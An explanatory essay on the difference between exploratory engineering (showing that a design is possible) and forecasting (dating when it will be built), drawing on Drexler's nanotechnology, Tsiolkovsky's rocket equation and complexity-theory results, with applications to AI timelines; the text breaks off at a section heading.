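# Exploratory engineering and forecasting as ways of reasoning about advanced AI

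## What do exploratory engineering and forecasting each ask?

Exploratory engineering and forecasting are two ways of reasoning about technology that does not exist yet. Exploratory engineers design and analyse systems that nobody can build yet, to learn what known science allows. Forecasters estimate the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use both, often in the same paragraph, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one kind of conclusion as evidence for the other.

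K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised the word "nanotechnology", supplies a convenient example. In 1992 he published designs for computers that would work by sliding molecular rods past one another. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into his proposals, lists among their performance figures 10¹⁶ instructions per second for each watt of power. Two quite different claims can carry that figure:

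- A machine of this design could perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt.
- Someone will have such a machine running by the end of 2030, with probability 1 percent.

The 1 percent figure is only an illustration. A physicist can check the claim about the design by going through the calculations of friction, heat, stiffness and error rates. Those calculations would not settle the claim about 2030, for which one would want to know who is paying for the research, how many steps remain between current laboratory work and the finished machine, and how long comparable steps have taken before.

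### The two logical forms

The claim about the design has the form

∃d : K(d) ∧ F(d) ≥ x

or in words: there is at least one design d that satisfies the constraints K and whose performance F is at least x. The constraints are accepted physical law together with whatever resources the analyst has stated, such as materials, energy or money. A statement of this form is an existence claim. It is also a lower bound on capability, since at least one machine can reach x and better machines may lie beyond it.

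Drexler has drawn the same comparison with logic. In a passage from his 2013 book, collected in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*, he likens a universal physical theory to a statement about all possible systems, which one counterexample can overturn, and an engineering design to a statement that some system exists, which one example can prove. This suits the designer, who may pick whichever case is easiest to analyse and ignore the rest. An upper bound on capability, a showing that nothing of a given kind can do better than some level y, is a much larger undertaking, because it covers every design that meets the constraints:

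∀d : K(d) → F(d) ≤ y

The second law of thermodynamics yields bounds of this kind. A designer's failure to think of anything better does not.

A forecast has the form

Pr(T ≤ t) = p

where T is the date on which the event happens (infinite, if it never does), t is the deadline and p is the probability. No design appears in this expression, and no date appears in the existence claim.

There is one logical link between them: nothing happens that was impossible. If S stands for "a workable design exists", then

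Pr(T ≤ t) = Pr(S) × Pr(T ≤ t | S)

Suppose a sceptic gives a molecular computer of the stated performance a one in ten chance of being able to work and, if it can, a one in a hundred chance of being built by 2030. The sceptic's forecast is then one in a thousand. A flawless design argument would make it certain that the machine can work, which would raise the forecast to one in a hundred. The machine would still be very unlikely to be built by 2030, even though the argument had fully established that it is possible.

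Publishing a design may also affect whether somebody builds it, by attracting money. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, credit this sort of analysis with prompting large investments in nanoscale technology, including the United States' National Nanotechnology Initiative. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, complains that the initiative's organisers excluded his proposals. Calculations of a design's stiffness or heat flow can't predict how funders will respond to it.

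A machine can be possible to build even if the chance that anyone will build it is close to zero. John Walker, who reviewed Drexler's 2013 book on his website Fourmilab, gives the example of a particle accelerator that circles the Earth's equator. He thinks engineers could almost certainly build one with unlimited funds and a few decades. Anyone asked to bet on its completion by 2050 would still bet heavily against it, for reasons unrelated to physics.

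The economist Robin Hanson makes the same point about Drexler's own subject in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013). He accepts that physical law permits manufacturing far beyond today's, but adds that this is consistent with technology growing at its present rate for a few more centuries before it reaches the limit, or with growth slowing by a factor of ten and continuing for millennia. Hanson guessed that the 27 years since Drexler's first book had covered 10 to 30 percent of the distance, leaving one to three centuries. (At a constant rate, those percentages leave roughly 60 to 240 years, so he rounded up.) Someone can accept every design calculation in Drexler's work and also accept Hanson's dates without contradiction.

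A forecaster can assign a high probability to a technology without having a design for it. Walker recalls that in the early days of integrated circuits, it was already clear from the laws of physics that a chip with a billion transistors would work if anyone could make it. Whether anyone would make one depended on whether engineers could solve a long series of increasingly expensive problems, and whether each generation of chips would sell well enough to fund the next. A forecaster who knew no device physics could have extended the historical trend in transistor counts and given high odds to a much denser chip in ten years, without knowing what it would look like inside.

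### Drexler's chapter on prediction

Drexler set out the distinction in his first book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular account of machines that would build things atom by atom. Its third chapter, "Predicting and Projecting", begins with three questions about the future of technology: what is possible, what is achievable, and what is desirable. Natural law limits what is possible. What is achievable is narrower, because it also depends on where people start and on how technologies compete and evolve. What is desirable depends on human hopes and fears, so neither physics nor probabilities can determine it.

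Exploratory engineering is about what is possible, while forecasting is about what is achievable. Drexler acknowledged in 1986 that forecasts tend to go badly. For example, engineers knew well before the space shuttle flew that such a vehicle could work, yet predictions of its cost and first launch date were off by billions of dollars and several years. He therefore distinguished technological projections from predictions. In his usage, a projection concerns what natural law permits, which doesn't change with elections or budget cuts, whereas a prediction concerns events, which do depend on such things.

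He also distinguished foreseeing technology from foreseeing science. Nobody can state the content of a future discovery, because stating it would mean having already made the discovery. Designing a machine in advance involves no such paradox. Before the Voyager spacecraft reached Saturn, scientists could say how sharp its pictures of the rings would be, but not what the pictures would show.

The chapter's best-known image is a race in which technology runs toward limits fixed by natural law. We can predict the finish line, but not the runners' path or pace. Drexler later shortened this to what Edge's *Drexler's Law* records as his First Law, that physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote his ideas, adds in its retrospective *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* that no one can confidently predict how, when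 and at what cost technology will reach those limits, because too many of the variables are human choices.

The finish line claim goes further than "this could exist" because it holds that people will eventually build the technology, but it falls short of a forecast because it gives no date. In the notation above, it puts Pr(T < ∞) near 1 and allows any value for Pr(T ≤ 2030). It also assumes that competition will keep driving development, a premise that no design analysis provides. The Foresight Institute's version therefore covers only technologies of commercial or military importance. The restriction matters because the equatorial accelerator is as consistent with physical law as any molecular machine, yet no one is racing to build it.

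In his foreword to Drexler's book, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, explains why the path is so much harder to foresee than the end. He argues that anyone who could see in detail which techniques would become feasible decades ahead could probably bring them about much sooner, which would make the predicted dates wrong.

### How the method got its name

Drexler taught a course at Stanford University in the late 1980s with the phrase "exploratory engineering" in its title. Muehlhauser and Hibbard trace the term to his 1991 essay "Exploring Future Technologies". They also apply it to a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman argued that known physics would allow an encyclopaedia to fit on the head of a pin.

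*Nanosystems* (1992), the technical book Drexler developed from his doctoral thesis, gives exploratory engineering a second name, "theoretical applied science". The name appears in the title of Appendix A, "Methodological Issues in Theoretical Applied Science", which includes a section headed "Certainties, probabilities, and possibilities". The book treats the two questions separately. Thirteen chapters cover physical principles, components and whole systems before Drexler turns to how such systems could be developed, and development time has its own section in the last chapter. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, treats the two names as equivalent and cites the appendix for the method's narrow purpose, which is to establish a minimum performance that physically possible devices could reach. Phoenix, who worked for a group that promoted molecular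 manufacturing, thought this purpose too modest. He believed such work is also the only rigorous way for scientific results to reach engineers.

People kept asking why nanotechnologists only talked about their machines and never built any. In *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994), the computer scientist Nick Szabo answered that this question mistook exploratory engineering for ordinary engineering. He said its purpose was to find out what people can and cannot build, and to show that such technologies *can* happen, not to predict that they *will*. He compared it to theoretical computer science, which starts from an abstract machine, works out what is easy, hard and impossible for it, and leaves the programming to others. He excluded designs for wormholes because the physics was too new, and hopes of a breakthrough in long-range weather forecasting because they amount to predicting a scientific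 theory that nobody has.

Szabo thought planning required more than knowing what is possible. He wanted to add what he called exploratory business plans, spreadsheets of costs and cash flow for ventures that no investor would currently fund. One of his own was for mining gold on Mars, assuming that ores there resemble those of prehistoric Earth. These plans were meant to give a sense of which possibilities were economically likely, so he had begun to move toward forecasting. But his assumptions about prices and trends were explicitly hypothetical, and a spreadsheet built on them yields a forecast only when someone estimates how probable they are.

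In 2009 Drexler described exploratory engineering as resembling the first, conceptual phase of ordinary design, but with a different purpose. His example, reproduced in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*, was spaceflight. Early in the twentieth century nobody had the skills or the metalworking to build a large rocket. But the physics of rocket propulsion was well understood, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures, so those who studied the matter were confident that rockets could reach orbit. The Russian pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published his analysis in 1903, and the first satellite went up in 1957. It was true throughout those 54 years that rockets could reach orbit, but for most of that time anyone who forecast a launch within the next year or two would have been wrong.

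Drexler contrasts exploratory engineering with forecasting in a passage from *Radical Abundance* (2013) that Hanson quotes. He writes that the method explores "the timeless implications of known physical law" and leaves aside the time-bound consequences of human action. On this account, exploratory engineering produces knowledge of what products are possible, whereas ordinary engineering produces the products themselves. That knowledge deserves more confidence the more carefully the designer has kept to questions that existing science can answer.

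### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast assigns a probability, or a spread of probabilities, to a stated event happening by a stated date. The event must be described exactly enough that people who disagree beforehand will agree afterwards on whether it happened. A forecaster who is unsure of the date can give a whole curve, such as a 25 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2036 (the median) and 75 percent by 2050. The curve need not ever reach 100 percent. Forecasters work from trends, similar past cases, causal models and expert judgement. Design studies can be another input, and Drexler urged policymakers to use them this way in *Molecular Manufacturing and Technology Policy*. He complained that existing pictures of future technology came partly from extrapolated trends and partly from an unspoken assumption that little would change. A single outcome seldom proves a probability right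 or wrong, so judging a forecaster requires a series of forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

A scenario is one connected story of how events might go, and it need not carry a probability. Drexler and Chris Peterson, with Gayle Pergamit, used several in *Unbounding the Future* (1991) to show readers what living with molecular manufacturing might be like. Scenarios are good for showing consequences that are missing from a probability alone, and for checking whether a chain of events is coherent. But adding detail makes a story less probable even as it makes it more vivid. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance, which a reader who finds every step plausible may not notice.

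Arguments about AI often use the following terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive work. Writers define that threshold differently, so a date for AGI means little unless its author specifies the threshold. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, and the term also covers how long that transition takes.

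### Powers and dates in one breath

Exploratory engineering claims and forecasts are easier to define than to keep apart, as Drexler's books show. In the letter that opens the 2006 edition of his first book, he says the book has lasted because it follows physics and broad principles rather than trends. A few pages later he writes that the abilities it describes may arrive sooner than most people would expect, and he bases this on the billionfold growth of microelectronics and DNA technology over fifty years, which is a trend. In an endorsement printed at the front, the futurist Ray Kurzweil saw a clear path to fully realising Drexler's concept within "the next couple of decades". Those decades have passed and it has not happened. In its description of *Radical Abundance* (Drexler, 2013), the publisher promises that "we will soon have the power" to produce far more at lower cost, a claim about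 timing that does not come from any calculation of what a molecular factory could do.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *How and why to read Drexler on AI* cites a review of predictions that seven futurists made in 1995 for roughly the next thirty years, in which Drexler came last. He had expected complete molecular assemblers by 2026, along with the revival of people frozen after death, uploaded minds, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. The commenter asks why anyone should trust what Drexler predicts today. The record is a strong reason to discount his dates, even though it is a single set of predictions, but a much weaker reason to doubt his designs. Hanson, who thinks Drexler's expectation of sudden nanotechnology is wishful, also thinks that little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong.

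People are more tempted to mix the two kinds of question when the subject is advanced AI, because the systems do not exist yet and people want to know both what they could do and when to expect them. Take the claim that superintelligence will arrive within ten years and will be running molecular factories a few months later. It contains two existence claims, that an AI of such ability is possible and that such factories are. It also contains two forecasts, of when somebody will build the AI and of how quickly the AI would get from a design to a working factory. A good argument for any one of these makes the others seem better supported than they are.

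The opposite fault is to forecast without describing what would get built. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from Epoch AI, a group that researches AI trends, points out that a figure for economic growth leaves the important questions open. Knowing that AGI would raise world output a hundredfold, for example, wouldn't settle whether people would have spread to the stars or whether AI systems could have made weapons capable of taking over the world. The group considers exploratory engineering the closest existing literature to what these debates lack. Drexler's current newsletter, *AI Prospects*, takes that approach to AI, examining the options it might open and the competitive pressures that narrow the choice among them.

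The expected date for one technology can also depend on expectations about another. Hanson estimated that full nanotechnology would take one to three centuries. A reader replied that this seemed right if human minds did all the work, but that with capable machine intelligence it would be quite reasonable to expect much faster progress. Hanson's estimate is therefore partly a forecast about AI.

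## How does an exploratory-engineering argument show that something is possible?

The simplest way to prove that a machine can work is to build it. Exploratory engineers have no working machine to show, so they need a design and calculations that others can check to support the claim that one is possible. In Appendix A of *Nanosystems*, Drexler set out the rules he followed, most of which are forms of caution.

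### From a function to a lower bound

The analyst first specifies what the system must do, with numbers where possible, such as putting a tonne into orbit or carrying out a logical operation with fewer than one error in a trillion. A vague goal such as "better transport" would give the calculations nothing definite to check. Drexler (1991), in *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, the MIT doctoral thesis behind the book, chose computing as the task for his machines. Computing is a convenient choice because a logic gate's output is either right or wrong, and one can calculate how often heat will cause an error.

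The next step is to choose which science to rely on. Phoenix quotes a passage of Appendix A in which Drexler rejects every device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics, a rule few people would dispute. Drexler then adds a stricter rule against anything "inadequately substantiated", such as a device that needs a material stronger than any that is known or that accepted physical models describe.

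A proposal that fails the stricter rule may still work. In 1903, seven years after the discovery of radioactivity, the rule would have excluded a rocket powered by it, because nobody knew how to release the energy on demand. In the 1960s, American engineers were running nuclear rocket engines on test stands. Exploratory engineers accept that they will miss some workable devices so that they make fewer false claims.

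The analyst picks a design that is easy to analyse from those that remain, even if another would perform better. Drexler, for example, designed a computer that used sliding rods. Electronic devices of the same size would probably have run faster, but rods and springs could be modelled more confidently, using fairly ordinary mechanics. An exploratory engineer can choose the slower design because it doesn't have to compete for customers, as a commercial product usually would.

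The analyst then adds design margins, making each part stronger, cooler or slower than the best estimate requires. Suppose the best estimate is that a machine can run at a billion operations per second before it overheats, but friction might be four times higher than the model predicts. If frictional heating rises with the square of the speed, halving the speed keeps the machine within its heat limit even at the higher friction. The analyst therefore claims 500 million operations per second as a lower bound on capability, though the real machine might run twice as fast.

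There is a further difficulty when the parts are molecules, since a machine might run perfectly once assembled and yet have no way of getting assembled. Drexler devoted the last part of *Nanosystems* to possible routes, which he found by backward chaining. He started from the finished manufacturing system, looked for a simpler system that could build it, then for a simpler one that could build that, until he reached things chemists could hope to make. Read forwards, his chain runs from molecular blocks that come together in a liquid, through simple machines that work in solution, to machines that handle diamond-like materials in an inert environment. The claim that such a route exists is a second existence claim, and every link in the chain needs its own support. (Chemists and physicists have disputed both the designs and the route.)

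### Inequalities and exact laws

Nobody can know exactly how a machine will behave without testing it, but a design argument mostly needs to show that certain inequalities hold, such as that the load on a part stays below its strength. Engineers can be confident that an inequality holds without knowing either side precisely, if the gap between the two is large enough.

Take a strut. Calculation puts the load on it at 10 kilonewtons, but the true load could be as much as 50 percent higher. Tests of similar struts put the strength at 30 kilonewtons, but a bad batch might have only two-thirds of that. In the worst case a load of 15 meets a strength of 20, and the strut holds. More generally, if the true load is at most (1 + a) times the calculated load, and the true strength is at least (1 − b) times the nominal strength, the part is safe whenever

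nominal strength / calculated load ≥ (1 + a) / (1 − b)

For this strut, the left-hand side is 3 and the right-hand side is 2.25. The load is almost certainly not exactly 10 kilonewtons, but the claim that the strut will hold is as reliable as the two error limits.

Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*, a set of extracts from *Radical Abundance*, gives Drexler's general version of this contrast. Scientists look for theories that make precise predictions, and this precision makes a theory brittle because a single good measurement can refute it. For example, Newton's laws make exact predictions for motion at any speed, which is how physicists found out that the laws are not exactly true. Engineers look for designs with a robust margin of safety.

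Tsiolkovsky relied on Newton's mechanics in his 1903 analysis of rockets. Two years later, Einstein published special relativity, which showed that Newton's laws are only approximate. Tsiolkovsky's conclusion still held, because the relativistic correction at the speed of a satellite is about one part in a billion, too small to matter given any rocket's margins. Szabo claims that new discoveries would not invalidate exploratory engineering designs in general, because they use only theories that passed their tests long ago. This is reasonable for conditions like those of the tests, but less so for a machine that puts familiar matter into unfamiliar conditions, where an effect that was always too small to notice may become important.

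Margins also protect only against errors in quantities that the analyst has thought of. A bolt twice as strong as necessary can still corrode, and a bridge that could carry ten times its traffic can still shake apart if the wind sets it swinging at its natural frequency. In complicated systems, small risks also add up. If a machine must satisfy 100 independent conditions, each with a 99 percent chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is only about 37 percent. The design therefore needs either margins so wide that each failure is very unlikely or spare parts that take over when something breaks. *Nanosystems* has a chapter on errors and damage, which covers misplaced molecules, broken bonds, damage from light and radiation, and the resulting lifetimes of components. It returns to redundancy when it discusses complete factories.

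### Designs with blanks in them

A sketch can show that something is possible even if it lacks half the details a factory would need to build it, provided that at least one way of filling in each missing detail would work and the design leaves room for it. For example, an architect who reserves a shaft for a lift can say that the building will have room for one before anybody has chosen the model.

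One heading in Drexler's appendix is "Unique answers (and confidence from 'uncertainty')", and the extracts on Farnam Street explain how uncertainty could be a source of confidence. If several theories of the same phenomenon seem plausible, all but one must be wrong, whereas if several designs for the same job will work, the engineer is sure of success and just doesn't know which to choose. If there are five different ways to make a pump, each with an independent 60 percent chance of working, the probability that at least one works is about 99 percent. This calculation doesn't hold if all five pumps depend on the same doubtful seal, because they will tend to fail together.

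*Nanosystems* uses this freedom heavily. In a chapter on structural components, Drexler estimates how many different diamond-like structures are possible. If the number is enormous, a designer can specify a part's shape and stiffness and expect that some arrangement of atoms will provide them, without having to identify that arrangement.

Critics reply that one hidden mistake could ruin the whole design. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that could copy themselves, Freitas and Merkle (2004) address this objection and concede that some part of any preliminary design will almost certainly turn out not to work. The damage depends on whether that part has a substitute. Builders can try another kind of valve if a rocket's valve leaks, but no redesign would save that rocket if its fuel turned out to contain a tenth of the energy listed in chemists' tables.

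Phoenix concludes from this that scientists should look for specific errors in the calculations and, if they find none, say "I don't know" and let engineers try. He is right that a general feeling of implausibility is not a refutation. But his rule supports the designer's case less than he seems to think. The lack of reported errors means little unless qualified people have looked for them, and a scientist who says "I don't know" has not agreed that the machine would work.

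### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

Drexler holds up Tsiolkovsky's result as the model for exploratory engineering. According to John Walker on Fourmilab, Tsiolkovsky's rocket was to burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen. Tsiolkovsky could show that known materials would be good enough for it, though he did not know how to build the engines, tanks, guidance system or launch site.

The core of the argument is one equation:

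change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(full mass / empty mass)

It follows from the conservation of momentum. A rocket that throws a little exhaust backwards gets a small push forwards. As the tanks empty, the same push acts on a lighter vehicle, so each further kilogram of propellant adds more speed than the last. Adding up all the small gains produces the logarithm. Solving for the masses gives

full mass / empty mass = e^(change in speed / exhaust speed)

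so the required mass ratio grows exponentially as the exhaust gets slower.

A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km/s. Gravity and air resistance slow the rocket on the way up, so engineers usually plan for about 9.4 km/s in total. The exhaust speed depends mainly on the propellant. Hydrogen and oxygen release about 13 megajoules for each kilogram of steam they form, and if all that energy went into motion, the steam would leave at about 5.2 km/s. Good engines reach about 4.4 km/s in a vacuum, while gunpowder exhaust reaches 1 km/s at best.

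| Propellant | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Full mass / empty mass | Share of launch mass left once the propellant is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | 1.0 | about 12,100 | 0.008% |
| Kerosene and oxygen | 3.0 | about 23 | 4.4% |
| Hydrogen and oxygen | 4.4 | about 8.5 | 11.8% |

The powder rocket would need twelve tonnes of powder for each kilogram of casing and cargo, which is impractical. The hydrogen rocket needs seven and a half kilograms of propellant for each kilogram of everything else, which might be just achievable with a light metal tank.

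The margin is small because the remaining 11.8 percent has to cover the tanks and engines as well as the cargo. Suppose a rocket weighs 100 tonnes at launch, and its tanks and engines make up 10 percent of its weight excluding cargo. It can then carry about 2 tonnes of cargo to orbit. At 12 percent, it cannot reach orbit even with no cargo. An analyst who had never seen a large rocket could not have trusted an estimate of that percentage to within two points.

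Staging solves this by letting the rocket drop its empty tanks on the way. If the same 100 tonnes is split into two stages that each supply 4.7 km/s, and structure makes up 10 percent of each stage, 7.3 tonnes of cargo reach orbit. At 12 percent, 6.5 tonnes do. Even at 30 percent, which would be a clumsy design, the rocket delivers about 390 kilograms, more than four times the weight of the first satellite, Sputnik 1. Two stages therefore leave a wide margin for error in the structural weight, which was the weakest estimate. Walker describes the 1903 rocket as multistage, but Tsiolkovsky published his work on what he called rocket trains in 1929, so this part of the argument probably came later.

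Tsiolkovsky's equation relates masses to speeds and contains no dates or prices, so nobody could have used it to predict when a satellite would fly or what it would cost. Tsiolkovsky, a provincial schoolteacher, could not build one himself, and the Soviet state, which eventually did, did not exist in 1903. He wanted people to settle in space, whereas the engineers who launched Sputnik used a missile that the state had paid for in order to carry nuclear warheads between continents. To forecast that motive, someone in 1903 would have had to foresee both the discovery of nuclear fission, which came in 1938, and a cold war.

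Even the fuel differed from the hydrogen Tsiolkovsky had proposed. Sputnik's rocket burned kerosene, and a hydrogen engine first helped put a vehicle into orbit in 1963. None of this counts against Tsiolkovsky's result, which didn't depend on builders following his design.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

The rocket equation also sets an upper bound. A rocket that carries all its own propellant and expels it at 1 km/s can accelerate at most about one part in 12,000 of its launch mass to 9.4 km/s, however many stages it has. This limit applies to every powder rocket, including designs nobody has thought of, because it follows from the conservation of momentum. But concluding from it that rockets would never reach orbit would have been badly wrong, because that also requires assuming that rocket builders will never use anything better than powder.

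Claims of impossibility often go wrong in this way, through a premise that seemed too obvious to state. Constructions are safer, because once a machine has reached a certain performance, that performance cannot later turn out to be impossible. A design on paper is less certain than a working machine because, like an impossibility claim, it depends on premises, in this case about the physics and the error limits behind its margins. But designers can keep to the conditions in which their premises are most secure, whereas an upper bound has to hold for even the strangest designs.

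The same difference appears in theoretical computer science, to which Szabo compared exploratory engineering. There, a construction is an algorithm with a proof that it works. Proving that no faster algorithm exists is usually much harder. Researchers have often had to settle for conditional results, which show that a problem is hard if some unproved hypothesis is true.

One of the most widely used of these was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed about 25 years ago. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made up of conditions on variables that can be true or false, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any setting of the variables satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings. Faster methods than trying them all have existed for decades, but according to the hypothesis every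 method must take at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest puzzles, where δ is some fixed number above zero, so better methods could reduce the exponent only by a constant factor.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released refutations that their AI models had found. "The Exponential Time Refutation" (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reported the news on the blog *Computational Complexity*. The refuted claim was that, for some fixed δ > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least exp(δn) time. According to Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). Since √log n increases without limit, the exponent eventually falls below δn for any fixed δ > 0, so constructing this one algorithm refutes the claim.

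√log n grows very slowly. It is about 3.7 for a puzzle with a million variables and reaches 10 only at about 10⁴³ variables. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field.

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that hundreds of papers start from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to show that other problems are hard, including problems about graphs, databases and computational biology. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimated that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look. A theorem of the form "if ETH is true, this problem has no fast algorithm" is still correct, but it no longer gives anyone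 a reason to think that the problem has no fast algorithm. The refutation doesn't supply a fast algorithm for each of those problems. It also leaves open whether P equals NP, because the new method, though faster than exponential, is still much slower than polynomial.

An exchange from ten years earlier shows how easily a condition gets left out. In 2015 Piotr Indyk and a co-author published a result about edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. The standard method takes time proportional to the square of the text's length, and they showed that no method could do substantially better "unless SETH is false", as their title put it. SETH is a stronger version of ETH, so it was also disproved in 2026. The *Boston Globe* headline was about computer scientists who had spent 40 years looking for a solution that doesn't exist. In *On "the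 moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"*, Piotr Indyk (2016) agreed that the headline left a lot to be desired, but pointed out that the assumption was in the paper's title, abstract, introduction and main text.

Indyk also wrote that he and most of the people he had asked thought the assumption was true, though he knew others disagreed. Ryan Williams of MIT was a public sceptic of ETH, and told the interviewer in October that he felt vindicated. The experts who believed these hypotheses had fairly good reasons, mainly that many clever people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. A long search without success is some evidence that there is nothing to find, but a claim of impossibility based on such a search deserves much less trust than one derived from a physical law such as the conservation of momentum.

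### Leonardo's machines and aircraft

Careful reasoning cannot make up for a missing science. In the chapter on prediction in *Engines of Creation*, Drexler illustrates this with Leonardo da Vinci, who drew many machines in the decades around 1500 and built few of them.

Some of Leonardo's designs were cranes, excavators and mechanisms of gears and bearings, and he had most of what the method requires for these. People had understood levers and pulleys since antiquity, so he could work out roughly what force a mechanism would deliver, and craftsmen knew from experience what timber, rope and iron would bear. He also described a way to measure a wire's strength by running sand into a basket hung from it until the wire snapped. He could therefore make a rough comparison between a load and the strength of the part carrying it, and use a thicker beam where the numbers were doubtful.

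Leonardo could not make such an argument for his aircraft. Most had flapping wings that the pilot would drive with his arms and legs. To show that one could fly, Leonardo had to show that its lift would exceed its weight. He could have weighed the machine, but nobody then knew how lift depends on a wing's area, shape and speed, or how much power it takes to stay up. His close observations and drawings of birds gave him no way to calculate the lift of a wing many times larger. He couldn't solve the problem with wider margins, because he couldn't tell how wide they had to be. About three centuries later, the English baronet George Cayley treated lift and propulsion as separate problems and began to measure the forces on wings. Applying exploratory engineering to AI requires asking whether the relevant science is more like Leonardo's knowledge of mechanics or his knowledge of flight.

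A person can fly by muscle power. In 1977 a cyclist flew the *Gossamer Condor* around a figure-of-eight course in California by pedalling to turn its propeller. The aircraft had a wingspan of 29 metres and weighed about 32 kilograms. Leonardo's wings were far too small and heavy to lift their pilot, and he could not have learned this from his drawings.

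## What did the dispute over molecular nanotechnology show about the method?

Molecular manufacturing, Drexler's proposal to build products with atomic precision using nanoscale machines, is the longest test of exploratory engineering. Drexler published a first version in 1981 and the full calculations in *Nanosystems* in 1992, so chemists and physicists have had more than thirty years to look for mistakes in them.

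Different objections to Drexler's machines support different conclusions. If the physics is wrong, the machines are impossible. If a part of the design is missing, the machines may still be possible, but Drexler has not shown that they are. If nobody can find a route from present tools to the first machine, the design could be sound and still go unbuilt for centuries.

### What *Nanosystems* claimed

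The central process is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot on a workpiece so that a bond forms only there. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas until they collide, and the chemist relies on differences in reactivity to get the right product.

Drexler summarised his claims in an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He described a desktop-sized factory that would use computers, conveyors and positioning devices to build objects large enough to see, including more factories. According to *Nanosystems*, each positioning device would place molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres and carry out more than a million operations per second, and a complete system could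 assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

These figures are consistent with each other. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ carbon atoms. Placing them in 10,000 seconds, one per operation, would take 5 × 10¹⁵ devices, each performing a million operations per second. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes a molecular arm 100 nanometres long, made of a few million atoms. If each arm had three million carbon atoms, all of them together would weigh about a third of a gram. The arms could work this fast because they are so small. A part a million times smaller, moving at the same speed, completes its stroke in a millionth of the time.

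The arms would also have to be very reliable. If one placement in a thousand went wrong, a part made of a million atoms would practically never come out perfect. At one error in 10¹⁵, only about one such part in a billion would have a fault. Drexler claimed the arms could be about as reliable as switching operations in a computer. The proposal therefore depends on a single small reaction being fast and almost free of errors, and most of the dispute has been about that reaction.

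### Smalley's fingers

Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American* he argued that a mechanical assembler would have to control every atom near the reaction, and so would need many fingers. Because the fingers would be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into a space a nanometre across. They would also be sticky, because the atom being moved would bond to the finger and would not come off. These objections were about physics, so if he was right, no machine of this kind could ever work.

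Drexler answered that none of his designs had such fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together and need no separate grip. He and several colleagues also pointed to the ribosome, the molecular machine in living cells that joins amino acids into proteins one at a time. It positions its materials without either problem, so the problems cannot be universal. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who became one of the best-informed critics of Drexler's proposals, also thought that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of them.

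In his 2003 letters, Smalley used the ribosome as an argument against Drexler. He wrote that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they cannot make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern industry, and that an assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry nobody knew. Smalley overstated the need for water, since the chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with very little water, but no known enzyme builds diamond.

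Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. He accepted that two molecules will react if a robot arm pushes them together, but said they will mostly react in the wrong way. The atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and the arm controls only a few of those dimensions. Drexler had written that if one set of conditions gives the wrong product, the designer can choose other conditions or another product. Smalley replied that the list of reactions that work reliably would be "very, very short".

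This objection is about whether the design is complete. A short list of reactions could be enough, because an exploratory engineer needs only one set that can make all the parts of one machine. Smalley gave no reason to think the list would be too short for that, but Drexler did not produce a complete set in the exchange. The feature illustrated a single reaction, for adding carbon.

Both men then claimed too much. Smalley treated Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea could not work. Drexler wrote that his analysis had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny, but it had probably received little. Moriarty reported around 2004 that most scientists at a recent workshop on nanoscale chemistry did not know Drexler's work beyond the "grey goo" myth, and that he was one of a rather small minority of physicists who had read *Nanosystems*.

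### Surfaces, thermal motion and black boxes

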